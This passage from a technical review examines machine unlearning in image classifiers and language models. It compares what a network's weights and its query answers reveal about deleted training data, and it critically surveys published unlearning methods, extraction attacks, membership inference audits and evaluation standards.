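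They turned this into an attack. For each network, they trained a simple classifier to recognise trucks from the truck logit alone, then measured the share of automobile pictures it classified as trucks. This share was 90% for retrained networks, 77% after plain fine-tuning, and only 7% and 10% after two established unlearning methods, SalUn and SCRUB. They did not test linear filtration. Because the attack uses a raw logit, part of the gap may come from the unnaturally low logits that normalisation is meant to correct. To bring the share closer to that of retrained networks, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues multiply each rescaled probability by e^(βs), where s is the similarity between that class and the deleted one and β sets the strength, and then fine-tune the network towards the result. This raised the share to 84%.

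Saved answers are a more direct problem. Under both the naive method and normalisation, deletion leaves the ratio between the probabilities of any two remaining classes unchanged, whereas full retraining would almost certainly change it. A customer who kept one old answer can therefore send the same picture again and, if the service returns precise probabilities, recognise the old model. Baumhauer and colleagues assume that the observer has no earlier outputs for pictures of the deleted class, but an old answer for a remaining class works just as well. The formal definitions do not cover an observer with saved answers, although customers of a closed API often keep them.

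### What stays in the network

Baumhauer and colleagues give a counterexample in which an operator keeps the old classifier but answers every query from a retrained one. In their experiment, this operator would score an advantage of about 0, which is better than linear filtration's 0.146, even though only linear filtration discards the old last layer.

Methods that change a network's weights can still come close to just filtering its logits. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, froze all of a network except its last layer. They trained that layer to copy the original network's outputs with the deleted class's logit set to minus infinity, so its targets were the naive method's probabilities. On CIFAR-10 this took 6.2 seconds, while the five published methods they compared it with took about 30 to 60 times as long. It came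 first on a membership inference test, which checks whether outputs reveal that a picture was in the training data, and second on a measure of distance from the retrained model's outputs. The frozen layers still held every feature they had learned about the deleted class.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, measured how useful such features remain by freezing an unlearned network's features and training a new last layer on all the data, including the deleted class. After one popular method, which fine-tunes on random labels, the network classified 0% of the deleted CIFAR-10 class correctly, but the new layer reached 92.5%, compared with 94% for the original network. The paper also found that methods that update only the last layer, and so leave the features unchanged, forget the class about as well as methods that update the whole network when judged by outputs.

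The 92.5% is less alarming given that the retrained network's features allowed 77.4%, although it had never seen the class. Features learned from other pictures transfer well to new ones, so the fair estimate of what the method left behind is the gap between the two figures. That gap reversed on CIFAR-100, where the retrained network reached 85.2% after the researchers deleted one class and the randomly relabelled one reached only 79%. Recovering a class from an unlearned network's features is evidence of incomplete removal only if a retrained network does clearly worse.

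### How "strong" and "weak" changed meaning

Baumhauer and colleagues (2020) gave two definitions, both requiring exact equality of distributions. The weak one was weak only because it compared outputs, and they described the pair as white-box and black-box variants of one idea. *Unrolling SGD* (Thudi, Deza and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction without those terms. It defines exact unlearning in two ways, one for the distribution of weights and one for the distribution of input-output maps. Approximate unlearning relaxes either definition by allowing a small distance instead of zero. Comparing whole input-output maps is stricter than comparing logits on one random input, and it would have ruled out the classifier that swaps cats and dogs.

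The 2023 survey by Xu and colleagues moved exact equality into its own category and made "strong" (for weights) and "weak" (for outputs) two kinds of approximate unlearning. After strong unlearning in this sense, an attacker may still recover some information from the model. The survey marks *Unrolling SGD* as lacking the strong/weak distinction, although that paper had made it under other names, and credits the distinction to later papers by other groups. *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks* (2024) uses the survey's scheme.

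Usage has since loosened further. Jeon and colleagues use "strong unlearning" for a model that is indistinguishable from a retrained one. They report that recent studies typically use similarity of outputs as a practical proxy for it, and argue that this is not enough. Their own measure estimates how much a network's intermediate features reveal about the deleted labels. It does not compare weight distributions or test outputs, so a network could do well on it and still fail the weight-level standard. A claim of "strong unlearning" in a recent paper may therefore refer to weights, to features or to resemblance in general, and readers need the paper's formal definition to tell which. The general definition that Yoon and colleagues gave in 2026 does not use the term. It leaves the measure of distance open but requires it to be explicit. For language models, their example of a distance between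 behaviours specifies both the prompts and the rule for turning probabilities into text.

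## How much weights and queries reveal about the same network

Certified removal gives an operator a limit on what a network's weights reveal, and linear filtration gives some evidence about its answers. Neither shows how much more a downloaded copy of the network would reveal than its answers do. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020) makes the two comparable by bounding the information about the forget set that an observer can get from a network's weights and from its answers to a set of queries.

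### From data to weights to answers

Golatkar and colleagues measure how much weights and queries reveal using mutual information, I(A; B), which is how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A on average. It is zero when A and B are independent, and one bit when B only answers a single yes-or-no question about A whose two answers were equally likely. They treat the retain set as known to the observer and the forget set F as a random draw from the population.

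Let y be some fact about the forget set, such as whether the volunteer who withdrew had diabetes. The quantities form a chain:

y ↔ F → w → S(w) → answers.

The forget set influences the trained weights w, the unlearning procedure S turns w into new weights S(w), and the network computes its answers from S(w). It follows that

I(y; answers) ≤ I(F; answers) ≤ I(F; S(w)).

The second inequality restates the post-processing rule. In practice S often uses F, so the chain is not strictly accurate at that step. The second inequality still holds because it depends only on the last arrow.

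Mutual information is less strict than (ε,δ)-indistinguishability because it is an average, while an (ε,δ) guarantee has to hold for every forget set. Suppose 1,000 forget sets are equally likely, and unlearning works perfectly for all but one, whose contents anyone can read off the model. The mutual information is only about 0.011 bits, although the people in that set have lost all protection.

Mutual information is hard to compute for a neural network, so Golatkar and colleagues instead compare the unlearned model to a retrained one. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same outcome. Mutual information equals the average KL divergence between the unlearned model's distribution for the actual forget set and its distribution averaged over all forget sets. Replacing the second distribution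 with any fixed one cannot lower the result, and the researchers use the distribution of a retrained model with noise added.

A model close to a retrained one therefore contains little information about the forget set, but a model far from a retrained one may also contain little. For example, a program that returns random numbers contains no information about the forget set, yet it is very different from a retrained model. A large value of the bound may mean that the forget set has left traces, or only that the unlearned model is unusual in some way unrelated to the forget set.

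### The two Gaussian bounds

The bounds take a usable form when the operator moves the trained weights to a new point and then adds Gaussian noise. The covariance matrix Σ describes that noise: how much each weight varies, and how the variations in different weights are related. The reference network trains on the retain set alone and then receives Gaussian noise with covariance Σ₀. The bounds are

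I(F; S(w)) ≤ E[ Δwᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ Δw + d(Σ, Σ₀) ] for the weights, and
I(F; answers) ≤ E[ Δfᵀ Σ′ₓ⁻¹ Δf + d(Σₓ, Σ′ₓ) ] for the answers to queries x.

E is an average over forget sets and random seeds. Each comparison pairs an unlearned and a retrained network that started from the same seed.

Δw is the gap between the unlearned and the retrained weights before either receives noise. Multiplying by Σ₀⁻¹ measures the gap relative to the noise. If every weight gets independent noise with standard deviation σ, the first term is the squared length of Δw divided by σ².

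The second term compares the two kinds of noise. For matrices A and B with k rows,

d(A, B) = tr(AB⁻¹) − ln|AB⁻¹| − k,

where tr adds up the diagonal entries and the vertical bars mean the determinant. It is zero if the noise is the same in both networks and positive otherwise. (The paper's main text prints a plus sign before the logarithm, but the proof in its appendix has the correct minus sign.) The exact KL divergence is half the sum of the two terms, so both bounds are valid but twice as large as necessary.

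In the bound for queries, Δf is the difference between the two networks' answers. Noise in the weights causes noise in the answers. If J is the Jacobian of the answers with respect to the weights, the noise in the unlearned network's answers has covariance Σₓ = JΣJᵀ. For the retrained network, the covariance is Σ′ₓ = J′Σ₀J′ᵀ, where J′ is the Jacobian at the retrained weights. These formulas assume that the answers vary linearly with the weights over the range of the noise. This is an approximation for a deep network, and the weight bound does not need it.

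The weight bound has one dimension per weight, while the query bound has only one per number the observer receives. If the unlearned network's noise has half the variance of the reference noise in every direction, each dimension adds 0.5 − ln 0.5 − 1 ≈ 0.19 to d. The total is about 193,000 for a network with a million weights and about 1.9 for ten independent answers.

Both bounds require the retrained weights, so an operator who wants to avoid retraining cannot calculate them. They help researchers compare methods on networks small enough to retrain.

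### Weights that no answer depends on

The other reason the query bound is smaller is that a change in the weights may not affect any answer. For example, a network with two weights, a and b, might answer every query x with a·x, so b is in the weight file but never affects an answer. Retraining gives a = 2 and b = 0, and unlearning gives a = 2 and b = 1. Both networks receive independent noise with standard deviation 0.1 in each weight.

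The noise is the same in both, so d is zero and only the squared terms matter. In the weight bound, the term is 1²/0.1² = 100. An observer with the file can see that b lies ten standard deviations from where it would be after retraining, and will almost never mistake one network for the other. In the query bound, the term is 0 because the answers agree for every x.

If a also differed, by 0.05, the query term would be 0.05²/0.1² = 0.25 at x = 1. It would be the same at x = 10, because the gap in the answers and the noise in them are both ten times larger there. Repeating the query adds nothing either, because the operator drew the noise once and built it into the weights. Every answer contains the same draw, so the observer cannot average it away. Averaging would reduce the noise if the operator added fresh noise to each answer.

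Whether the 100 represents a real leak depends on why b is 1. If unlearning always sets b to 1, no matter who withdrew, then b shows that the operator ran the procedure but reveals nothing about the forget set. If b depends on the withdrawn volunteer's age, the file discloses the age but the answers do not. Golatkar and colleagues expect deep networks to have many such directions because they have far more weights than they need. Changing the forget set can move the trained weights along these directions, and an observer with the weights might use that movement to infer something about the forget set.

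The query bound can be large even when the two networks give similar answers. The bound divides the gap between the answers by the retrained network's noise, which is tiny for inputs where that network's answer barely responds to its weights. A gap of 0.01 with a noise standard deviation of 0.001 gives a squared term of 100. An observer who can find such inputs learns more than the size of the gap suggests.

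### The 2020 experiment

Golatkar and colleagues also proposed an unlearning method designed to reduce both bounds. It assumes that the operator fine-tuned a pre-trained network, so that the weights changed only slightly and the outputs are roughly a linear function of them. In a linear model, the final weights from training with and without the forget set have exact formulas. The operator adds the difference between them to the network's weights, then adds noise that is larger in directions that matter little for the retained data.

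The linear model replaces the Newton step used in certified removal. The Newton step breaks down when a network has more weights than training examples, because the loss is flat in some directions and so doesn't determine where retraining would have ended. The linear model does determine an end point, because gradient descent from the pre-trained weights moves only along the gradients of the training examples.

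The tests were small. The researchers took 500 images, 100 from each of five classes, from CIFAR-10 and another 500 from a collection of face photographs. In each case they removed 25 randomly chosen images of one class. They used two architectures, All-CNN and ResNet-18, which they had pre-trained on other classes, and ran each experiment three times. The comparison methods were plain fine-tuning on the retain set and the noise-based method from the same group's *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (2019), which had introduced the bound on information in the weights. A retrained network supplied the target value for each measure:

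- error on the forget set, the retain set and the test set
- the success of a membership inference attack that looks at how spread out the output probabilities are
- time to relearn, meaning the number of epochs of fine-tuning on all 500 images until the loss on the forgotten ones falls to the original network's level
- the two information bounds

The new method came close to the retrained network on these measures. The 2019 method needed so much noise to forget the 25 images that it also damaged accuracy on the other 475. Fine-tuning on the retain set did poorly throughout, including on time to relearn. The researchers interpret fast relearning as a sign that information remains in the weights, and later work applies relearning tests to language models. The network's scores on the forget set can also be too low. If an attack rates the forgotten images as less familiar than images a retrained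 network has never seen, the difference reveals the removal.

More noise lowered both information bounds and raised the test error. At the same test error, the query bound was orders of magnitude smaller than the weight bound. This compares a full copy of the weights with a single query, so it is weak evidence about an observer who sends thousands. Both bounds are also upper limits, so their ratio does not show how much less information the answers contain than the weights.

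Queries on the forgotten images leaked much more than queries on retained or test images. The linear model suggests this is because both end points of training fit the retained images and so give the same answers on them. The end points differ only along the gradients of the forgotten images, and an imperfect removal probably leaves errors in similar directions. An observer who already has a person's records is therefore best placed to check whether the network still reflects them.

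The method does not scale to large datasets because its formula uses a square matrix with one row for each pair of a retained image and a class. The matrix has 2,375 rows for the 475 images here, but would have a billion for a million images in 1,000 classes. Golatkar and colleagues said the method was not ready for production use.

### Whether weights help to identify training records

The membership attack in these tests used only output probabilities. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) seemed to justify this in *White-box vs Black-box*, where they proved that the best possible attack depends only on the network's loss on the record being tested. An attacker with the weights therefore has no advantage over one who can only query the network. They assumed that training produces each set of weights with a probability that depends only on its training loss.

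Ordinary training does not behave that way, according to *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* (Suri, Zhang and Evans, 2024). Stochastic gradient descent takes fixed-size steps on random batches, and the weights it produces also depend on the slope and curvature of the loss. Suri and colleagues derived the best membership inference attack under this more realistic description. One term in the attack is the squared length of H⁻¹∇ℓ, where H is the Hessian of the training loss and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the record. This vector is essentially the Newton step that certified removal would take to delete the record, and computing it requires the weights.

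The resulting attack beat earlier ones in simple settings. The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped near the trained weights and that its curvature stays the same when one record is removed, so it is an approximation for large networks. Even so, it removes the main theoretical reason to think that testing a network through queries is as good as testing its weights.

### Whether enough queries reveal the weights

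Golatkar and colleagues left open whether an observer with unlimited queries can always choose inputs that determine every weight. If so, the difference between the two bounds would only be a matter of time and cost.

In the linear model the answer is straightforward. An observer who knows the pre-trained network can calculate each answer's slopes, so each answer gives one linear equation for the weights. If all weights have the same noise, the squared term in the query bound is

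‖PₙΔw‖² / σ²,

where PₙΔw is the part of Δw that lies in the directions covered by the first n queries. It can only grow as queries accumulate. With ten million weights and 1,000 independent answers, a Δw that pointed in a random direction would have about one ten-thousandth of its squared length in the covered part. The share rises to 100% once the queries cover every direction.

The table uses the same two weights as before, a and b, where b is wrong by 1 and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. In the second network, b affects the answers.

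| Network | Weight bound | After query 1 | After query 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer = a·x | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer = a·x₁ + b·x₂, queries (1,0) then (0,1) | 100 | 0 | 100 |

In the second network, two queries give the observer everything the file would. The order of the queries also matters, because a first query of (1,1) would already have returned 50. No number of queries helps in the first network.

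Queries from different customers count together if the customers share their answers. A classifier with ten million weights that returns ten scores per query has returned ten million numbers after a million queries. From then on, the number of queries alone no longer guarantees that the bound for queries is smaller than the bound for weights. Any difference between the two has to come from directions in weight space that the answers do not reveal.

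Real networks always have some of these directions. Many use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A network that computes 3·ReLU(2x) gives the same answer to every query as one that computes 1.5·ReLU(4x), because doubling the weight going into a neuron cancels out halving the weight coming out. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, also leaves every answer unchanged. An observer who sees only the answers can't distinguish such networks, so even unlimited queries can't recover the exact weights.

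In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) measure how much these symmetries hide by counting the independent directions of weight change that show up in the answers, given as many queries as necessary. For every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer, the maximum count equals the number of weights (including the constants added in each neuron) minus the number of hidden neurons. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 79,510 weights, so answers can reveal up to 79,410 independent quantities.

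In the best case for the observer, that leaves little hidden. But the count is a maximum over all possible weights, and a particular trained network may not reach it. Grillo and Montúfar also show that some networks have further hidden directions even though none of their neurons is redundant.

The count also assumes that the observer can send any input. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) gives a toy example with restricted inputs. The inputs to an inner layer of width 64 span only eight dimensions, so 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one of its matrices can change without affecting any output. The number of neurons in the layer can also change, from 32 to 34. The part of the network that queries cannot reveal is therefore large if the observer can send only ordinary images or text, and may be very small if the observer can send any list of numbers.

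Queries also only partly determine the weights of attention, the component that lets language models combine information from different words. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proves that an observer who can send arbitrary vectors can recover the parameters of a simple model with one attention head, using a number of queries roughly proportional to the square of its width. These parameters are products of the matrices that a typical model stores, so different stored matrices can give the same products. The paper also proves that, for models with several heads, the answers do not always determine even the products.

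### Recovering models through an API

Researchers have recovered small networks almost completely from queries alone. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, rebuilt image classifiers with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copies' outputs were within 0.04% of the originals' on 73% of the input space. Their method requires a known architecture, freedom to send any input, and raw outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed the need to know the architecture by recovering the number and size of the layers together with the weights. An operator of a small ReLU network that returns precise scores should therefore assume that determined customers can obtain something close to its weights.

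Matching a network's answers is weaker evidence of recovery than matching its weights. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) points out that a model can agree with another on a test set without having its weights. This difference matters for unlearning because the query bound covers a copy trained only to imitate a network's answers, whereas recovering the weights up to their symmetries also lets the observer calculate slopes and curvatures.

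Commercial language models are much harder targets because they accept text rather than arbitrary numbers, have billions of weights and return answers with limited precision. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, nevertheless recovered the complete final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries. OpenAI had given permission and confirmed the sizes they found. The final layer turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary, so the scores follow a pattern that can be used to work out the layer.

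Even this recovery was only up to a change of coordinates. Rotating the internal numbers and applying the opposite rotation to the final layer leaves every score the same, and Carlini and colleagues prove that no one can determine the exact layer from the scores. For ada, whose internal list has 1,024 entries, such a rotation has 523,776 free numbers. Carlini and colleagues also saw no obvious way to extend the attack beyond one layer. Khilar argues that the obstacle is the hidden directions below that layer, which a better algorithm would not remove. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) describes complete recovery as impractical for models with billions of weights.

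The attack relied on API options that exposed or adjusted the scores of individual words. OpenAI and Google restricted those options after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack, which reduced what queries could reveal. Such restrictions still let some information through. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) shows that when a service returns only the highest few scores, each reply still narrows the range of possible values for the model's full set of probabilities.

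## Tests that try to tell unlearned models from retrained ones

Anyone who doubts that an operator has removed some data can retrain a model without it and try to tell that model from the unlearned one. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* turns this check into a game with fixed rules. The Johns Hopkins researchers who devised the game used it to test four published unlearning methods, and they could tell the unlearned models from retrained ones for all four.

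### The guessing game

An operator plays against an observer, who knows the operator's training and unlearning programs.

1. The observer chooses the entire training dataset.
2. The operator trains the original model on it and gives that model to the observer.
3. The observer chooses the forget set.
4. The operator unlearns the forget set from the original model, and separately trains a new model on the retain set.
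5. The operator tosses a coin to decide the order and presents the two new models.
6. The observer says which of them is the unlearned one.

In step 5, the observer receives both models' weights in the weight version of the test but can only query the models in the query version. A method passes only if every observer with realistic computing power has at most a negligible advantage over chance. In cryptography, an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/λ as the security parameter λ grows. For example, 2^(−λ) is negligible, but 1/λ³ is not.

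The observer receives the original model's weights in both versions. The query version therefore describes someone who kept a copy from an earlier open-weight release, or a former employee, rather than an ordinary customer of a closed API, who never had those weights. The researchers chose such a strong observer because a method that withstands it also withstands weaker ones, though a method that fails may still be safe against customers.

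Retraining always passes, so the researchers also require unlearning to take less computation than retraining. (The printed inequality is reversed, evidently by mistake.) They add an accuracy condition to exclude an operator who returns an untrained model, but the game already does this, because an untrained model is easy to tell from a trained one.

### Four methods that failed

The experiment used ResNet-18 networks trained for 50 epochs on CIFAR-10. Three of the four unlearning methods have no formal guarantee. Bad-teacher unlearning trains the network to imitate a randomly initialised one on the forgotten images, amnesiac unlearning tries to reverse the updates from batches that contained those images, and selective synaptic dampening shrinks the weights that matter most for them. The fourth, Zhang and colleagues' certified method, takes a Newton step and then adds noise.

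The observer used two simple tests. One ran a membership inference attack on both models. Unlearning methods often lower the attack's score on the forgotten images below that of a network that never saw them, so an unusually low score is evidence of unlearning. The other added noise to each forgotten image and measured the KL divergence between a model's outputs and the original model's. Unlearned models usually stay closer to the original than retrained ones do.

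With 128 trials per setting, the observer was right more than 60% of the time at every size of forget set, and more often for larger sets. It was right every time when the forget set was a whole class of 5,000 images. It was also right every time against the certified method, with 1,000 forgotten images and five noise levels from 0.00001 to 0.1. As the noise grows, the unlearned model's answers go from too close to the original's to too far from them. They should match a retrained model's somewhere between 0.001 and 0.01, where the observer would have trouble telling the two models apart, but the researchers tried no value in that range.

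Both tests use only the models' answers, so the four methods failed the query version of the standard and therefore the weight version too. The second test also needs the original model, which the observer does not have under an ordinary output-level standard. The membership test does not need the original model, so it is better evidence about a closed API.

The perfect score against the certified method is consistent with its certificate. By Zhang and colleagues' theorem, noise of 0.1 per weight gives an ε more than 48 times the maximum length of the weight vector (with δ = 0.00001). For a network with about eleven million weights, an ε that large guarantees nothing.

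### What the theorems prove

A nearest-neighbour classifier passes these tests if training stores the records in a fixed order. It labels a new input by looking at the most similar stored records, so unlearning means deleting records from the store. The result is the same file that training on the retain set would have produced. If training shuffled the records at random, the unlearned file would keep the original's order, and an observer with the original could tell it from a retrained one.

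A deterministic unlearning program fails if training is random, because an observer with the original model can run the same program and recognise the result. This goes wrong only if the retrained model happens to be identical. If p is the highest probability that retraining gives to any one model, this happens with probability at most p, and the observer can then toss a coin. It is therefore right with probability at least

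1 − p/2,

which is practically 1 for a neural network with random starting weights.

The printed proof leaves out the coin toss and gets a bound of only 1 − p, which is slightly too weak for the theorem. For example, training that returns one of two models with equal probability meets the paper's condition of at least one bit of entropy, but the printed bound is then 50%, no better than guessing. With the coin toss the bound is 75%, and the theorem holds. In the query version, the observer can still run the program because it has the original weights, but it then needs a query on which the two models answer differently.

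This theorem covers amnesiac unlearning, selective synaptic dampening and Guo and colleagues' certified removal, which adds noise only during training. The paper also classes Zhang and colleagues' method as deterministic, but that method adds fresh noise to every weight at removal, so the only evidence against the method is the experiment.

If training has no randomness, the observer can run the retraining itself and so recognise the retrained model. The paper concludes that unlearning must then reproduce the retrained model exactly. The proof supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because an unlearning program that errs with negligible probability would also pass. In the query version, only the answers have to match, so the weights could differ.

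The last theorem concerns operators who leave the model unchanged and add random noise to its answers, as in differential privacy. The observer can ask as many questions as it likes and each answer leaks a little, so this method passes the test only if ε is negligible for every answer. Since ε limits the effect of a single record, removing all n records one by one changes the answers by at most nε. That is still negligible for any realistic n, so the service would answer almost like an untrained model. The researchers reach the same conclusion by letting the observer delete the whole dataset. They limit the result to noise in the answers, so it doesn't rule out adding noise during training.

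### How strict a negligible advantage is

In the earlier example, the noise was ten times as large as the gap between the centres of the unlearned and retrained weights, and ε was about 0.48, which most of the literature would consider a good certificate. But an observer who knows both centres and receives one model of each kind can tell which is which 53% of the time, which is a failure in the game. Reducing the observer's advantage to one in a billion would take noise about 280 million times as large as the gap, which would make any model useless.

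The test is harder to pass because the observer also has a copy of the original model. An unlearned model can be within the certified distance of a retrained one but shifted toward the original, and the observer can look for that shift. An (ε,δ) certificate still holds against this observer if the noise is added at removal and the proof covers any starting weights, as in Koloskova and colleagues' noisy fine-tuning. But their guarantee is relative to a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps, whereas the game uses a model that has only been retrained.

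The Johns Hopkins researchers suggest relaxing the game by allowing a small fixed advantage or by withholding the original model. They write that certified removal with a tight enough bound may be a viable alternative in the second case.

### Measuring ε from below

An observer's success rate can be turned into a number that is comparable with a certificate. If δ is zero, an observer who is right with probability a proves that

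ε ≥ ln( a / (1 − a) ).

This is the earlier limit on guessing, solved for ε. It also holds for an observer who sees one model of each kind. In the worst case, telling the models apart is like telling apart two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and one that lands heads with probability 1 − p. An observer who flips each coin once, picks the one showing heads as the first coin, and guesses at random when they match is right with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p, the same as with a single coin.

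A 60% success rate in the guessing game rules out any ε below 0.41. Guessing correctly in 128 out of 128 trials rules out any ε below about 3.7, with 95% confidence. Both figures apply to a guarantee meant to hold against someone who has the original model.

The result of such a test depends on how strong the attack is. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) compares a common membership attack, which uses the same rule for every example, with one that builds a separate rule for each example. Against two leading unlearning algorithms, the common attack was right less than 60% of the time and the tailored one more than 70%, which raises the lower bound on ε from at most 0.41 to at least 0.85. Unlearning also increased leakage about more than half of the training examples that nobody had asked to remove.

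Sarmasarkar and colleagues published a more systematic audit in July 2026. They divide the data that might be forgotten into batches, train a model on the retain set and a random half of the batches, and then unlearn those batches. The model never sees the other half. An auditor reads the unlearned model's answers on all the batches and guesses which ones it was trained on. If unlearning works, the two halves look alike to the auditor. The number of correct guesses over many runs gives a lower bound on ε with 95% confidence.

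On CIFAR-100, with randomly chosen forget sets, the bound was 142.5 for Zhang and colleagues' Newton method, 81.5 for fine-tuning on the retain set, and 79.5 for raising the loss on the forget set and then fine-tuning. The bound was about 0 for noisy fine-tuning and very small for rewind-to-delete, which goes back to an earlier checkpoint, continues training on the retain set and adds noise at the end.

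Sarmasarkar and colleagues attribute the 142.5 to a certificate that assumes a convex loss, but too little noise is the likelier cause. Zhang and colleagues' theorem covers deep networks if the noise is very large. The audited network still classified 51% of test images correctly, which would have been unlikely with that much noise. It also classified 67% of the forgotten images correctly, far above its score on images it had never seen.

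The near-zero bounds for the certified methods are weaker evidence than they look. The auditor tested these methods with six batches of 750 images, and there are only 20 ways to choose three batches out of six. By the paper's formula, even perfect guessing in all 100 runs would have given a bound of about 3.2. The auditor tested the uncertified methods with 4,500 single-image batches, which allow a far higher bound. When the researchers audited loss-raising with nine batches of 500 images, its best bound fell from about 90 to 1.3. Part of the gap between the certified and uncertified methods therefore comes from the test settings.

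The audit result for noisy fine-tuning was zero even at a target ε of 100,000, where the certificate guarantees nothing, so the audit may be too weak to detect the remaining influence of the deleted data. Rewind-to-delete's theory requires training on all the data at every step, and the resulting network was only about 4% accurate, so it had little information to leak. The main audit also assumes δ = 0, while the certificates rely on a positive δ. The audit came closer to the certificate on simple convex problems, where the theory is exact. In one such test, the certified ε was 10 and the measured bound was 2.5.

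### The same models attacked by queries and by weights

In *WARP*, Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) tested six unlearning methods against both a query attack and a weight attack, using ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and forget sets of about 1% of the training data. Both attacks try to distinguish forgotten images from images that were not used in training. For the query attack, the researchers trained 64 additional networks and unlearned data from them to learn what outputs for forgotten images typically look like. The weight attack compares the gradients that an image produces in the original and unlearned networks.

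In the table, AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random forgotten image above a random unseen one, so 0.5 means guessing. The last two columns give the share of forgotten images that the attack identifies while wrongly flagging at most 0.1% of unseen ones.

| Method | AUC, queries | AUC, weights | Identified, queries | Identified, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NegGrad+ | 0.545 | 0.642 | 1.2% | 0.4% |
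| SCRUB | 0.543 | 0.700 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| PGU | 0.636 | 0.659 | 2.4% | 0.7% |
| SalUn | 0.572 | 0.721 | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| SRF-ON | 0.509 | 0.670 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Bad teacher | 0.725 | 0.938 | 0.0% | 3.7% |

The weight attack had a higher AUC than the query attack for every method. SRF-ON, for example, looks almost perfect under the query attack but clearly leaks through its weights. In the last two columns, however, the query attack identified more images for four of the six methods. Anyone with the weights can also run the query attack, so the weight attack was not the best one available in those four cases. The query attack is more dangerous for unusual images. Its AUC was 0.91 for both PGU and SalUn on the 1% of forgotten images that the network had memorised most.

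The weight attack also uses the original network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of access to the unlearned model's weights. Some of the gap comes from having the original network, and a person who downloads only the unlearned model can't run the attack.

*WARP* is a defence that moves the weights in directions that barely affect the network's answers on the retain set, using symmetries like those that limit how much queries can reveal about weights. It reduced the weight attack's AUC against PGU from 0.659 to 0.533. It makes the forgotten data's trace harder for these attacks to find, but it gives no (ε,δ) bound against other attacks, and nothing in it brings the weights closer to those of a retrained network.

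In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker with only the unlearned model could identify which classes the operator had removed. For each class, the attacker searches for an input to which the model assigns that class with high probability. An attacker with access to the weights can follow the gradient, while one who can only query the model uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates trial images. If even the best input gets a low probability, the attacker concludes that the class was removed.

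The paper measures success as the share of classes that the attacker correctly labels as removed or not removed, and treats 50% as random guessing. But all four datasets have ten classes, so an attacker who always answers "not removed" scores 90% when one class has been removed and 70% when three have.

| Attacker | One class removed | Three classes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers "not removed" | 90% | 70% |
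| Queries, average of five methods | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| Queries, retrained models only | 78.5% | 77.1% |
| Weights, average of five methods | 98.5% | 91.2% |
| Weights, retrained models only | 99.8% | 89.0% |

The query attack does worse than this trivial answer when one class is missing and only slightly better when three are. The weight attack clearly beats it in both cases, and here the attacker doesn't have the original model. But retraining is one of the five methods, and the missing class is as easy to identify from retrained models as from the others, so neither standard hides which class an operator removed.

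### Definitions about weights, tests about answers

Much of the field states its goal in terms of weights but tests outputs. The 2023 NeurIPS unlearning competition, which drew 1,121 teams, is an example. Teams had to make a network that predicts age from face photographs forget some of the people in its training data, in about a fifth of the time that retraining would take. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) defines success as (ε,δ)-indistinguishability in the space of model parameters, which is the weight-level standard, but its test uses a single number for each forgotten photograph, the rescaled probability that a network gives to the correct answer.

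To estimate ε, the organisers collected this number from 512 unlearned and 512 retrained networks and looked for the thresholds that best separated the two groups. If the best rule wrongly flags a share FPR of one group and misses a share FNR of the other, then

ε ≥ ln( (1 − δ − FPR) / FNR ), and ε ≥ ln( (1 − δ − FNR) / FPR ).

With a false-positive rate of 10%, a miss rate of 50% and a negligible δ, the second bound is ln 5, about 1.6. A photograph's points halved with each additional 0.5 of ε. A team's score was the average of these points over all photographs, adjusted for lost accuracy.

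By the post-processing rule, a large ε in this test disproves the weight-level claim, but a small ε is only weak evidence for it. The test measures each photograph separately, and a thousand independent answers that each satisfy ε = 0.1 may together satisfy only ε = 100. The test also doesn't use the weights. The method with the best forgetting score before the adjustment for accuracy pruned 99% of the network's weights, which would probably be easy to notice in the file.

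The organisers chose to measure outputs because attacks on millions of weights are hard to compute. In a footnote, they cite earlier work where access to the weights did not always improve an attack. Suri and colleagues have since undermined the main theoretical argument for that view. Hayes and colleagues note that comparing whole distributions of weights requires retraining many networks. These are good reasons to measure outputs, but a paper that does so should claim only an output-level result.

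To save computation, the competition derived all 512 unlearned networks from one original network. This made the test stricter than the definition, which also averages over the randomness of the original training. As in the guessing game, the test in effect compared unlearned and retrained networks when the original was known, and a method with little randomness of its own did worse. Triantafillou and colleagues later repeated the evaluation with new original networks. One of the top methods, which adds no explicit noise, scored higher, but the ranking of the others hardly changed.

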